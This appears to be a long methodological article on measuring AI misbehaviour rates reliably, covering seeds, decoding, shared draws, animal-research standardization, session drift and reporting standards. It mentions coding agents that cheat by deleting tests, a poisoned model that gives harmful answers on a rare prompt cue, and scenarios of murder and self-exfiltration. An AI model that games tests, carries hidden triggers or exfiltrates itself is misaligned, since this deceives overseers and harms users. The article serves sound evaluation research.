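With a fixed seed, the whole answer repeats if the token probabilities are the same, but it may not if rounding has shifted them slightly. Suppose the probability of "Yes" moves from 50% to 51.6%. The same random number then selects a different word whenever it falls between 0.500 and 0.516, which happens in 1.6% of draws. A long answer contains many draws, so at least one will probably select a different word, and the text after it will change too.

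When a seed reproduces a run exactly, reusing it adds no information. Suppose a coding agent cheats in 20% of runs, and a laboratory runs it 1,000 times with seed 42 and everything else fixed. The laboratory gets 1,000 copies of one run, so the agent cheats either every time or never, and with four seeds in five it would look perfectly honest.

It is better to give each run its own seed, for example 1 to 1,000. The misbehaviour rate is then calculated from 1,000 separate draws, and anyone with the same set-up can regenerate any run to examine it. The laboratory should choose the seeds before it sees any results, because a researcher who tries enough seeds can find one on which a model behaves well.

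### What greedy decoding measures

An agent that cheats in 20% of sampled runs will, apart from the effects of rounding, either always cheat or never cheat under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding therefore does not show the model's ordinary behaviour with the noise removed. It would if sampled answers scattered around a central one, as measurements of a table scatter around its true length, but there is no central answer between cheating and not cheating.

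Greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives the first token A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The most probable continuation has a probability of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a text with a probability of 0.06, although the most probable text beginning with B has a probability of 0.36. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce the B text six times as often as the greedy one.

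Greedy decoding can also make a model less capable. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, a coding agent's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0. An experimenter who chose temperature 0 to get less noisy results would be studying a weaker agent than the one people use. Greedy decoding is the right setting for studying a product that runs at temperature 0.

### Higher precision

Higher precision makes the differences caused by the order of additions so small that they rarely change which of two tokens ranks higher, although the order itself can still vary. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, switching from BF16 to FP32 prevented nearly all of the divergence between greedy answers. Each number takes up twice as much memory in FP32, so a model that only just fits on a GPU in BF16 will not fit in FP32.

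### Batch-invariant kernels

Another approach uses batch-invariant kernels to remove the cause of the rounding differences. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Unlike ordinary kernels, batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order no matter how many other requests the server is handling.

Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations in a language model that involve long sums. In the easiest, which rescales the model's internal numbers, each core can compute whole sums by itself, even if this leaves other cores idle when the batch is small. For matrix multiplication, the researchers used the same configuration for every batch size, which made it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

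The third operation was attention, through which a model draws on earlier tokens. In a long conversation, even a single request involves a very long sum, and splitting it among several cores saves a lot of time. Ordinary software sets the number of pieces to keep the cores busy. It might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and two pieces of 500 at another, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, the software always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

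Calculations stored from earlier requests can also change where the blocks begin and end. Suppose the software works in blocks of 32 tokens, and the server has stored the results for 80 of a request's 128 tokens. If the software handles the stored and new tokens separately, it needs five blocks, three for the 80 stored tokens and two for the 48 new ones. With nothing stored, it needs only four. The new version avoids this difference by arranging all the tokens in one consistent layout before adding anything.

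The batch-invariant kernels that made all 1,000 greedy answers about Richard Feynman identical are slower than the default software. Thinking Machines measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the researchers improved the attention kernel. At that speed, a laboratory can complete about 62 runs in the time the default software takes to complete 100. The researchers had not put much effort into optimization, so the slowdown could shrink.

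Their experiments used vLLM, an open-source program for running models on a server. At the time, in September 2025, neither vLLM nor the similar program SGLang gave repeatable greedy answers by default. vLLM has since added batch invariance as an option, which is still in beta. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, users switch it on by setting one variable when they start the server. It works on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have tested it on several dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The option may slow the server down, according to the page, which gives no figure. The page's examples use a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, so experimenters can sample randomly and still repeat a run exactly.

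The option has not always worked. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found in *Batch-invariance* that, with the first version, none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant on their machines. In 2026, the software developer monishver11 reported in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* that an automatic test of the option failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 chip. A laboratory that relies on batch invariance should therefore check it, for instance by sending a prompt alone and then among fifty others and comparing the two answers token by token.

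Thinking Machines also notes that a different GPU or software version can still change the results. The option is set on the server, so someone who only sends prompts to a commercial service cannot turn it on.

### Shared random draws

Controlling the random draws is more useful when a laboratory wants to compare two models. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, suggest giving both models the same random numbers, so that chance doesn't favour either one. In their example, a laboratory unknowingly compares two copies of one model. The copies would always give the same answers as each other with shared draws, but with separate draws they would disagree on some questions by chance, and the laboratory could need many runs to establish that they were equally good.

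Their experiments use the Gumbel-max method of drawing tokens. For each token *i* in the vocabulary, the software generates a random number $G_i$ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(\log p_i + G_i), \qquad G_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

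Here $u_i$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Each token is chosen with exactly its own probability $p_i$, so the method does not change how either model behaves by itself. To share the draws, the software uses the same $G_i$ for both models. Running both with the same seed can be enough, because the standard sampler in PyTorch, an AI library, already works this way.

Suppose the first model answers a yes-or-no question "yes" with probability 0.6 and the second does so with probability 0.5. The first model answers "yes" when $G_{no} - G_{yes}$ is below log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and the second when the same difference is below 0. The difference is below 0 in 50% of cases and below 0.405 in 60%, so the models disagree only in the 10% in between.

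| Outcome | Independent draws | Shared draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "yes" | 30% | 50% |
| Only the first answers "yes" | 30% | 10% |
| Only the second answers "yes" | 20% | 0% |
| Both answer "no" | 20% | 40% |
| Average difference | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.49 | 0.09 |

With independent draws, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two models' variances, 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.49. With shared draws, the difference is 1 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 2 percentage points, a laboratory therefore needs 1,225 pairs of runs with independent draws but only 225 with shared draws.

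Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove a general formula for the saving. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' scores under shared draws, and $Y'$ is the second model's score under a separate draw, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y') = \mathrm{Var}(X - Y) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

The covariance measures how much the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws. In the example it is 0.2, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.49 and 0.09. Sharing the draws doesn't change the precision of the estimate if the covariance is zero, and reduces it if the covariance is negative.

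Using the Gumbel-max method matters when there are more than two tokens. A simpler sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval for each token, then picks the token whose interval contains a single random number. Suppose the first model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.4, 0.38 and 0.22. With the simpler sampler, the number 0.79 selects B for the first model and C for the second, even though B gained more than C. This happens only because the boundary between B and C moved from 0.8 to 0.78. It can't happen with Gumbel-max. If B wins for the first model, it also wins for the second, because its total rises by more than C's and A's falls. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect sharing random numbers to help with other samplers too, but less.

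One experiment used multiple-choice questions on computer science to compare versions of the open-weight model Llama with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. Sharing the draws reduced the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by 40%, and by as much as 75% for the most similar pairs of models. On mathematics and programming problems, sharing draws helped only with closely related models, such as an 8-billion-weight model and a compressed copy of it. For other pairs, shared draws were no better than independent ones.

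The same reasoning applies to one model under two prompts. In the earlier three-token example, a warning reduced cheating from 67% to 24% at temperature 1. Sharing draws would reduce the variance of the difference only from 0.41 to 0.24, so the laboratory would still need about 60% as many runs as with independent draws. Sharing helps most when the two conditions differ only slightly, but small differences also take the most runs to detect.

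Shared draws help less with long texts. The answer in the yes-or-no example is a single token, but longer answers differ from the first token on which the models disagree. After that, the software applies the same random numbers to different sets of probabilities, so a draw that determines whether to delete a test in one text may determine where to put a comma in the other. If two models disagree on 0.5% of tokens while their texts still match, 37% of pairs will match after 200 tokens, but fewer than 1% will after 1,000. Shared draws can then reduce the variance only if the early part of the text largely determines the outcome. They can also fail to help with short answers. The answers to the mathematics problems were single numbers, so the lack of benefit there probably reflects how much the models' probabilities differed.

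Sharing the draws can also change the result of a comparison. It leaves the average difference between two models the same, but not the share of contests that each one wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example in which three models answer two questions, with the following chances of a good answer:

| Model | First question | Second question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70% |
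| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% |

If a judge compares the models in pairs and researchers rank them by how often they win outright, model 3 comes first and model 1 last with independent draws. With shared draws, model 1 comes first and model 2 last, which matches the order of their averages. Collecting more runs would not make the two rankings agree.

### Standardization in animal research

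Animal researchers have long debated how much of an experiment to hold fixed. Many expected standardization to reduce the number of animals they needed and make results easier to repeat elsewhere.

Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, tested this expectation by running the same six behavioural tests on eight strains of mice in three North American laboratories at the same time. They matched the equipment, the procedures and much of the environment. The supplier shipped the mice on the same day, and the experimenters in all three laboratories wore the same kind of gloves (Martić-Kehl, Schibli and Schubiger, 2012, *Can animal data predict human outcome?*). The strains differed markedly on every test, but behaviour also differed systematically between laboratories. On some tests, the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory.

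However, MacKay and Anholt (2007) point out that many differences between strains have held up across laboratories and decades. In a follow-up study they describe, the part of the strain differences that depended on the environment averaged 17% of the main effects for movement and 18% for alcohol preference.

Hanno Würbel used the term "standardization fallacy" for the idea that stricter standardization makes results more reproducible. Laboratories cannot copy each other's buildings, staff and air, so each one standardizes to its own conditions. The more strictly it does this, the more its results may apply only there. The proposed remedy is to vary conditions deliberately within each experiment. Würbel and colleagues reported almost perfect reproducibility across four repeat experiments when they varied just two factors. Jonker, Guenther and Engqvist (2013) later questioned this finding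 in *Does systematic variation improve the reproducibility of animal experiments?*

Richter, Garner and colleagues then tried the remedy in six laboratories (*Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, 2011). Each laboratory tested 64 female mice from two inbred strains. In the standardized half of the experiment, all the mice were 12 weeks old and had the same nesting material. In the varied half, they were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or things to climb on. The researchers compared the strains on 29 measures of behaviour.

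The differences between strains were slightly more consistent across laboratories in the varied half (p = 0.049), but the improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for where each cage stood in the rack (p = 0.076). The laboratory still had a large influence in both halves, usually changing only the size of a strain difference but sometimes reversing its direction. For example, one strain explored a new object for much longer than the other in Giessen, but for less time in Zürich.

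Later attempts with other factors had mixed results. Von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022), in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, had three people instead of one test the mice in each of three laboratories, and reproducibility did not improve. Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues (2023), in *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, mixed mice from five breeding sites. The same experimenter visited all six laboratories with the same equipment, yet differences between laboratories accounted for 15.3% of the variance, the same share as when each laboratory used mice from a single site.

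Time of day looks more promising. *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* (Bodden, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues, 2019) found that two strains differed on several measures of anxiety and exploration in the morning or at noon, but not in the afternoon. When the researchers regrouped their data to simulate experiments that mixed two testing times, the results became more consistent. They did not test this in separate laboratories.

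A meta-analysis of stroke research in rats supports the case for variation less directly. Usui, Macleod and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of variation suggests that embracing variability improves both replicability and generalizability*, examined how much the volume of brain damage varied among untreated rats in 778 studies. The standard deviation was about 24% of the average overall, but it ranged from 18% to 53% depending on how the experimenters blocked the blood supply. Treatments reduced the damage by 33% on average and made the relative variation between rats 32% larger. Usui and colleagues argue that methods that produce more varied damage would give more repeatable results, but their data don't show whether the results repeat more often.

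In *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility*, Witjes, Boleij and Halffman (2020) write that the main benefit of standardization is to prevent unintended differences between treated and untreated groups. They describe studies in which mice lacking a gene called NLRP6 seemed more prone to inflammation of the colon. When another team compared the mutants with normal mice from the same litters, which share gut bacteria, the gene made no difference. Differences in gut bacteria had probably caused the earlier results. Witjes and colleagues conclude that tight control suits research into how a disease works, while research meant to lead to a treatment may need more varied animals.

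### Fixed prompts and fixed seeds

The standardization fallacy applies most clearly to a fixed prompt. A laboratory that always tested its mice in the afternoon would have missed several differences between the strains, however many mice it used. Likewise, a laboratory that tests a model with one prompt may get a result that holds only for that wording. With Dubiński and colleagues' poisoned-recipe model, for example, more seeds or more runs of the road-trip prompt might never have revealed the harmful answers that the fishing-trip prompt produced.

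With language models, this mistake can be harder to notice. Crabbe and colleagues could not make three laboratories identical, which is how they discovered that their results depended on the laboratory. Two AI laboratories, by contrast, can reproduce every token if they use the same weights, prompt, seeds, chips and software. Their agreement would confirm that the first laboratory reported its result correctly, but it would not be evidence that the result holds for any other prompt. Witjes and colleagues similarly argue that exactly repeating an animal experiment may only repeat the original error.

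A single fixed seed also limits a result to one case, but this is much easier to correct. Biologists have spent years looking for a factor that, when varied within one laboratory, reproduces the differences between laboratories. An AI researcher can change the seed without knowing what it affects, because every seed is another draw from the same distribution. Prompts are more like cages and testing times, because the researcher has to choose what to vary. The disappointing results with ages, experimenters and breeders suggest that the changes have to resemble the ways real situations differ, and that varying whatever is convenient, such as the names in a story, is not enough.

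The argument for standardization also applies to comparisons between groups. If a laboratory wants to know whether a warning reduces cheating, the runs with and without the warning should use the same model, temperature, software and list of seeds, just as the NLRP6 study needed mice from the same litters. The laboratory can still use fifty different scenarios, as long as each one appears both with and without the warning.

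## Randomizing runs across conditions and reporting their spread

Random allocation spreads existing differences between animals across the groups of an experiment. Runs of one model have no such differences before the software samples the first token, so a laboratory can assign runs 1 to 100 to one condition and runs 101 to 200 to the other without creating unequal groups.

The circumstances of the runs can still differ. If the laboratory does the first hundred runs on Monday and the second hundred on Thursday, the server may be busier on one of those days, the company may have updated the model in between, or the laboratory may have changed the grader (the person or model that decides whether a run counts as misbehaviour). Experimenters therefore need to randomize when and how they measure each condition, rather than which runs go into it.

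### A gap that disappeared

Differences between measurement sessions can be as large as the effects researchers are looking for, as de la Fuente and Conmy found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026). They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in several ways intended to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. They scored each version by averaging its misbehaviour rates in two types of scenario, "murder" and "exfiltration", with 300 runs of each. In one comparison, two conditions appeared to differ by 8.3 percentage points when measured in separate sessions, but the gap was 0.2 percentage points when the researchers measured them together.

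With 600 runs per condition, the standard error of such a gap is at most 2.9 points, so chance within a single session would rarely produce a gap of 8.3. The second gap is equally uncertain and is compatible with a true difference of 5 points in either direction. The change from 8.3 to 0.2 is about two standard errors if the misbehaviour rates were near 50%, and more if they were lower, so chance may have contributed to it. The researchers attribute the change to drift between batches of measurements but do not identify what caused the drift.

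They also remeasured the original Qwen3-32B in three batches. Its score ranged from about 0.40 to 0.46, although its weights never changed. With three batches of this size, chance alone would produce a range that wide roughly one time in ten, so these figures are only weak evidence of drift.

The grader caused a clearer problem. An earlier grader, GPT-4.1, flagged about twice as many murder cases as it should have, and the size of the error depended on which version of the model it was grading. Using GPT-4.1 for every condition would not have corrected this, because its errors would still have biased comparisons between conditions. De la Fuente and Conmy switched to a different grader and used it for all the murder rates they published. They also set the grading software to report no rate if any request to the grader failed. Otherwise, missing grades could have counted as good behaviour.

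### Time of day and model updates

Server load follows people's working hours, so a model's performance might too. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked a dated version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. The question had four statements about batteries and light bulbs, and the model got a quarter of a point for each one it judged correctly. The average score over 6,930 answers was 0.63, with no significant upward or downward trend. But the researchers found six significant cycles, with periods from about 9 hours to 7 days. They say these cycles accounted for 20% of the variance. Together, the cycles could move the score by 0.14 from peak to trough.

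The published figures provide weaker support than this suggests. The 20% refers to the variance of ten-answer averages, not of single answers. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers would have a standard deviation of 0.082 even if time had no effect. The paper's figures imply that the averages had a standard deviation of about 0.083, so chance could account for nearly all of their variation. The researchers also tested nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, so they could expect about four significant cycles from chance alone.

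Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that companies may send requests to compressed versions of a model when servers are busy, but they did not test this. They recommend spreading measurements evenly over a full week. This is sensible even if the cycles turn out not to be real, because it takes little effort when a program sends the requests.

A more obvious danger is that the model changes between batches. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) compares agents that received translated documents with agents that received English ones. The experimenters ran three of the conditions in one batch, but the English baseline and the fully translated condition came from batches at least a day earlier. The company providing the model offered no fixed version, so it could have changed the model in between. One of the differences this could have distorted was only 1.11 percentage points. The paper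 acknowledges that the experimenters did not repeat all the conditions in the same period, in reverse order, which would have settled the question.

Dated model versions reduce this risk, but the servers behind them can still change. OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" that identifies the server configuration. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can use it to detect a change but cannot go back to the earlier configuration.

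### Mixing the conditions over time

Suppose a model's cheating rate rises steadily from 15% to 25% over a day because of some change on the server, and a warning in the prompt has no effect. If the laboratory does all the runs without the warning first, they average 17.5%, and the later runs with the warning average 22.5%. The warning then seems to increase cheating by 5 points. More runs would make the laboratory more confident in this false effect, because the standard error of the difference shrinks to below 0.6 points with 10,000 runs in each condition.

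If the laboratory shuffles the order, both conditions average about 20%. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026), a study of how well models recommend what a student should learn next, shuffled the 400 requests it sent to each of six commercial models so that all the conditions were spread over the collection period. The shuffle was reproducible, so another laboratory can send the requests in the same order.

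Strictly alternating the two conditions also works against a steady drift, but it can fail if something on the server alternates too, for example if the software sends requests in pairs and the first of each pair always has less stored text to reuse. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends blocking, which means grouping trials that share the same circumstances, including every condition in each group, and randomizing the order within each group. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) describes an experiment with 16 blocks of 20 requests. Each block covered every combination of two models, two ways of formatting a theory and five theories. If the service had changed between the eighth and ninth blocks, each format would have had half its runs before the change and half after.

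Researchers can also measure all the conditions at the same time. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares companies' chatbots with their APIs. The experimenters held each question until every session was ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds. This keeps drift over time from affecting the comparison, but a company can still send two simultaneous requests to different versions of a model.

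Experimenters who control the sampler can mix runs from the two conditions and also give them the same random draws. Shared draws reduce the noise in a comparison, and mixing prevents a bias that would remain even without noise.

### Batches of mice and repeated baselines

Measurements in animal laboratories also vary over time. Karp, Wilson and colleagues (2020) cite evidence in *A multi-batch design to deliver robust estimates of efficacy* that untreated mice at several highly standardized institutes fluctuated unexpectedly from batch to batch on every quantitative trait studied. They recommend dividing an experiment into several small ones run at different times, each with its own treated and untreated animals. In their example, researchers tested a cancer drug in three batches, with six to eight mice per group in each batch.

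The analysis then has to compare treated and untreated mice within each batch. In simulations, Karp and colleagues found that pooling all the mice made real effects harder to detect, because differences between batches added to the apparent error. Pooling matters less for a yes-or-no outcome such as cheating. If the cheating rate varies between days with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 20%, differences between days account for less than 2% of the variance among single runs, so pooling does little harm provided that each day has the same number of runs in both conditions.

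A treatment may also work better in some batches than in others. Karp and colleagues recommend counting this variation as part of the error. That makes an effect harder to establish, but the conclusion applies beyond the batches tested. A laboratory that tests a warning on five different days could likewise count the variation in the warning's effect between days as part of the error.

Sometimes researchers have to compare results from different sessions, for instance when they train a new model months after the others. De la Fuente and Conmy measure the original model again in every session and combine results across sessions only if its score is consistent with its earlier ones.

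This check is quite coarse. With 600 runs in each of two batches, the original model's score would have to shift by about 5.6 points for the change to be statistically significant, so a drift of 3 points would usually go unnoticed. The original and fine-tuned models may also respond differently to a change on the server. A repeated baseline can detect large problems, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the conditions together.

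The order of the runs can matter again when a model grades them. *AMEL* (2026) reports an experiment in which small models judged many items in one long conversation. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the probability of a "no" rose from 0.07 at the third position to 1 by the fourteenth. When good and bad items alternated, there was no significant drift. The later items in the fixed order were worse, so the rise doesn't establish an effect of earlier judgements. Still, a laboratory can easily avoid the risk by grading each run in a new conversation and not telling the grader which condition it came from.

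### Variation between questions and between runs

Once the runs are complete, a report needs to explain how uncertain the result is. Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and part from the random draws. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two as follows. Let $A(x, \epsilon)$ be model *A*'s score on question *x* with random draw $\epsilon$. Then

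$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The first term is the variance between questions, which Wang calls data variance. The second is prediction noise, the variance between runs on a fixed question. With *N* questions and *K* runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}_{\text{data}} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{pred}}}{K}\right)}$$

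Extra runs reduce only the prediction noise. To reduce the rest of the error, a laboratory needs more questions.

Prediction noise makes up a larger share of the variance when researchers compare two models on the same questions. Suppose both models have a 90% chance of solving one question and a 10% chance of solving another. For each model, the variance between questions is 0.16 and the prediction noise is 0.09. The models have the same chance of success on each question, so the variance between questions cancels out when their scores are subtracted. The prediction noise of the two models adds up to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

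Real models are less closely matched, but Wang found the same pattern in comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs. Models with similar overall scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so prediction noise is usually the larger part of the standard error in a paired comparison. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the part due to questions was typically less than half the part due to prediction noise. For two versions of a coding model that came from the same starting point, it was about a sixth. Averaging 36 runs per question would then reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value, and further runs, however many, could reduce it by only about another 30%.

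In the laboratory's case, suppose the warning's effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the prediction noise in the difference has a variance of 0.32.

| Scenarios | Runs of each scenario per condition | Total runs | Standard error of the warning's average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 8.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.9 points |
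| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.7 points |

Running each scenario ten times is useful, but another ninety runs add little. If new scenarios are easy to write, one run each of 500 scenarios is better than 100 runs each of 50. If the laboratory cares only about these 50 scenarios, the variance between them is no longer a source of error, and more runs keep improving the estimate.

Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. On a test of code understanding, Wang found about the same total variance at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. Most of it came from prediction noise at 0.8 and from variance between questions at 0.2.

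All of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, and misbehaviour may be concentrated in fewer scenarios than wrong answers are. If a model misbehaves only when a scenario contains a rare cue, as the model trained on poisoned fish recipes mostly did, differences between scenarios could account for more of the variation than differences between runs, even in a paired comparison. Researchers could check this if the results of each run on each question were published.

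Those detailed results also give a better estimate of prediction noise. Many researchers run a whole test five times and calculate the spread of the five overall scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of one made by measuring the spread on each question and then averaging. Researchers can calculate both estimates from the same runs.

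Wang criticizes some test developers for using only run-to-run noise in their confidence intervals. Such an interval measures how much the score would change if they repeated the same questions, but not if they used equally good new ones. Both sources of variation matter for coding agents, where Bjarnason and colleagues found that a single-run score could change by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they chose.

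### How many runs a rate needs

For one model in one scenario, the uncertainty is simple to calculate if the runs are independent. An approximate 95% interval for a rate *r* measured in *n* runs is

$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

For the coding agent that cheated in 20 of 100 runs, the square root is 0.04, so the interval is roughly 12% to 28%. Four times as many runs would halve its width.

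Comparing two rates takes more runs than many people expect. Suppose a laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of runs it needs in each condition is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection (the power). Distinguishing 20% from 30% requires 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 runs per condition.

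| True rates | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Comparing rare behaviour also takes many runs, even when one model shows it twice as often as the other.

With only 100 runs per condition, a laboratory would detect a true difference between 20% and 30% less than 40% of the time. When it did, it would probably overestimate the difference, because an observed gap has to be at least about 12 points to be statistically significant.

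When no run misbehaves, the formula for the interval gives zero plus or minus zero, as if the laboratory had proved that the behaviour never happens. A better approach is to find the highest true rate at which a clean result would not be surprising. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no misbehaviour in 100 runs is $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so 100 clean runs are still consistent with a true rate near 3%. In general, the upper limit after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*, so a laboratory needs about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate above one in a thousand.

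A laboratory can also decide when to stop as the results come in. It can safely continue until an interval is narrow enough, but continuing until a difference becomes significant raises the false positive rate. If two conditions are the same, a laboratory that tests after every 100 runs, up to 500, will find a significant difference at some point about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

These calculations assume one trained model and one scenario, so they do not cover claims about a training method or about other scenarios.

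### What a report should state

Someone who wants to repeat or interpret an experiment with repeated runs needs the following information.

| Information | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates of the runs | A company can change a model or its servers without changing the name |
| Temperature, nucleus setting (top-p) and any other truncation | These settings change misbehaviour rates and can hide rare behaviour |
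| Sampling seeds | Others can regenerate a run and confirm that each run was a separate draw |
| Software, numerical precision and hardware | They can change greedy answers and determine whether an agent runs out of time |
| Order of the runs | Conditions measured in separate sessions may differ for other reasons |
| Grader and its error rate | A grader may make more mistakes in one condition than in another |
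| Number of prompts and runs per prompt | Repetitions of one scenario are not evidence about other scenarios |
| Number of separately trained models | A claim about a training method depends on it |
| Spread between runs, prompts and trained models | Without it, nobody can tell whether a new result agrees with the old one |

For agents, hardware includes the computer they work on, and a failure caused by too little memory can look like a failure of the model. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, adjusted the time, processing power and memory for each task. Agents then ran out of time or hit errors less often, which reduced the noise in their scores.

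Reporting the spread is essential because runs on a commercial service usually can't be repeated exactly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose that a replication succeeds when it recovers the same distribution of results rather than the same text. If one laboratory finds cheating in 20 of 100 runs and a second finds it in 26 of 100, the difference is about one standard error, so the two results agree. A reader could not determine this if the first laboratory had published only "20%". Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also warn that a measure can be stable and wrong. For example, a grader that always mistakes a harmless edit for cheating will give very consistent results.

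Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) provide a good example of such reporting in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They gave five models a 62-item political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. They recorded the exact model version, time and sampling settings for every request. Their tables report the spread between runs separately from the sensitivity to the choice of items. GPT-3.5's economic score was 4.8 points further to the right in French than in English, and no language difference had a between-run standard deviation above 1.1 points. They also disclose that they tested an alternative translation in separate sessions, so readers can allow for possible drift.

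For the coding agent, the statement could be short. It would list one model organism from one training seed, temperature 1 and top-p 1, sampling seeds 1 to 100, and BF16 on one type of GPU, with the GPU and software version named. It would add that all runs used one scenario and were run in shuffled order with the comparison condition on a stated date. It would then report that the agent cheated in 20 of 100 runs, with a 95% interval of 12% to 28% that covers only variation between runs.

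### Standards for animals and for language models

The ARRIVE guidelines, which many journals ask researchers to follow when reporting animal studies, already cover most of the statistical items. The 2020 version has ten essential items. Researchers must identify the experimental unit, give the number of units in each group and explain how they chose that number. They must also describe how they randomized the animals, how they dealt with the order of treatments and measurements, and who knew which animals were in which group. They must report results with a measure of variability and, where possible, a confidence interval.

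The closest equivalent for language models is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social science that Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues present in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They asked a panel of experts to vote on possible items in two rounds, with 80 experts in the second, and kept the 14 that more than two-thirds of the panel supported.

| Subject | ARRIVE | GUIDE-LLM |
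|---|---|---|
| What the researchers tested | Species, strain, sex and age | Model name, size, exact version and date of access |
| Conditions | Housing and procedures | Prompts, temperature, seed, memory and type of access |
| Sample size | Number of experimental units, with reasons | Number of runs |
| Randomization and order | Required | No item |
| Hiding the condition from the assessor | Required | No item, but asks about human checks of the model's output |
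| Spread of the results | Required | No item |

The checklist covers the model and its settings thoroughly. The explanatory notes on its form, which *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reproduces, also mention top-p. But a researcher could complete all 14 items without reporting the spread of the results, the numerical precision or the number of separately trained models. The last omission is understandable because most behavioural scientists use existing models, but it would be a serious gap in a study of model organisms.

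Government guidance is still developing. NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced draft practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March 2026. A related NIST report uses statistical models to separate the sources of variation in the scores of 22 language models on three tests, much as Wang does. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document for evaluations. The document does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents, such as their reliability and the set-up of the computer they work on.

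When a company doesn't disclose its hardware, precision or batch sizes, researchers who use its commercial service can record these items as unknown. They can still report the date, order and result of each run, and measure every condition in the same session.
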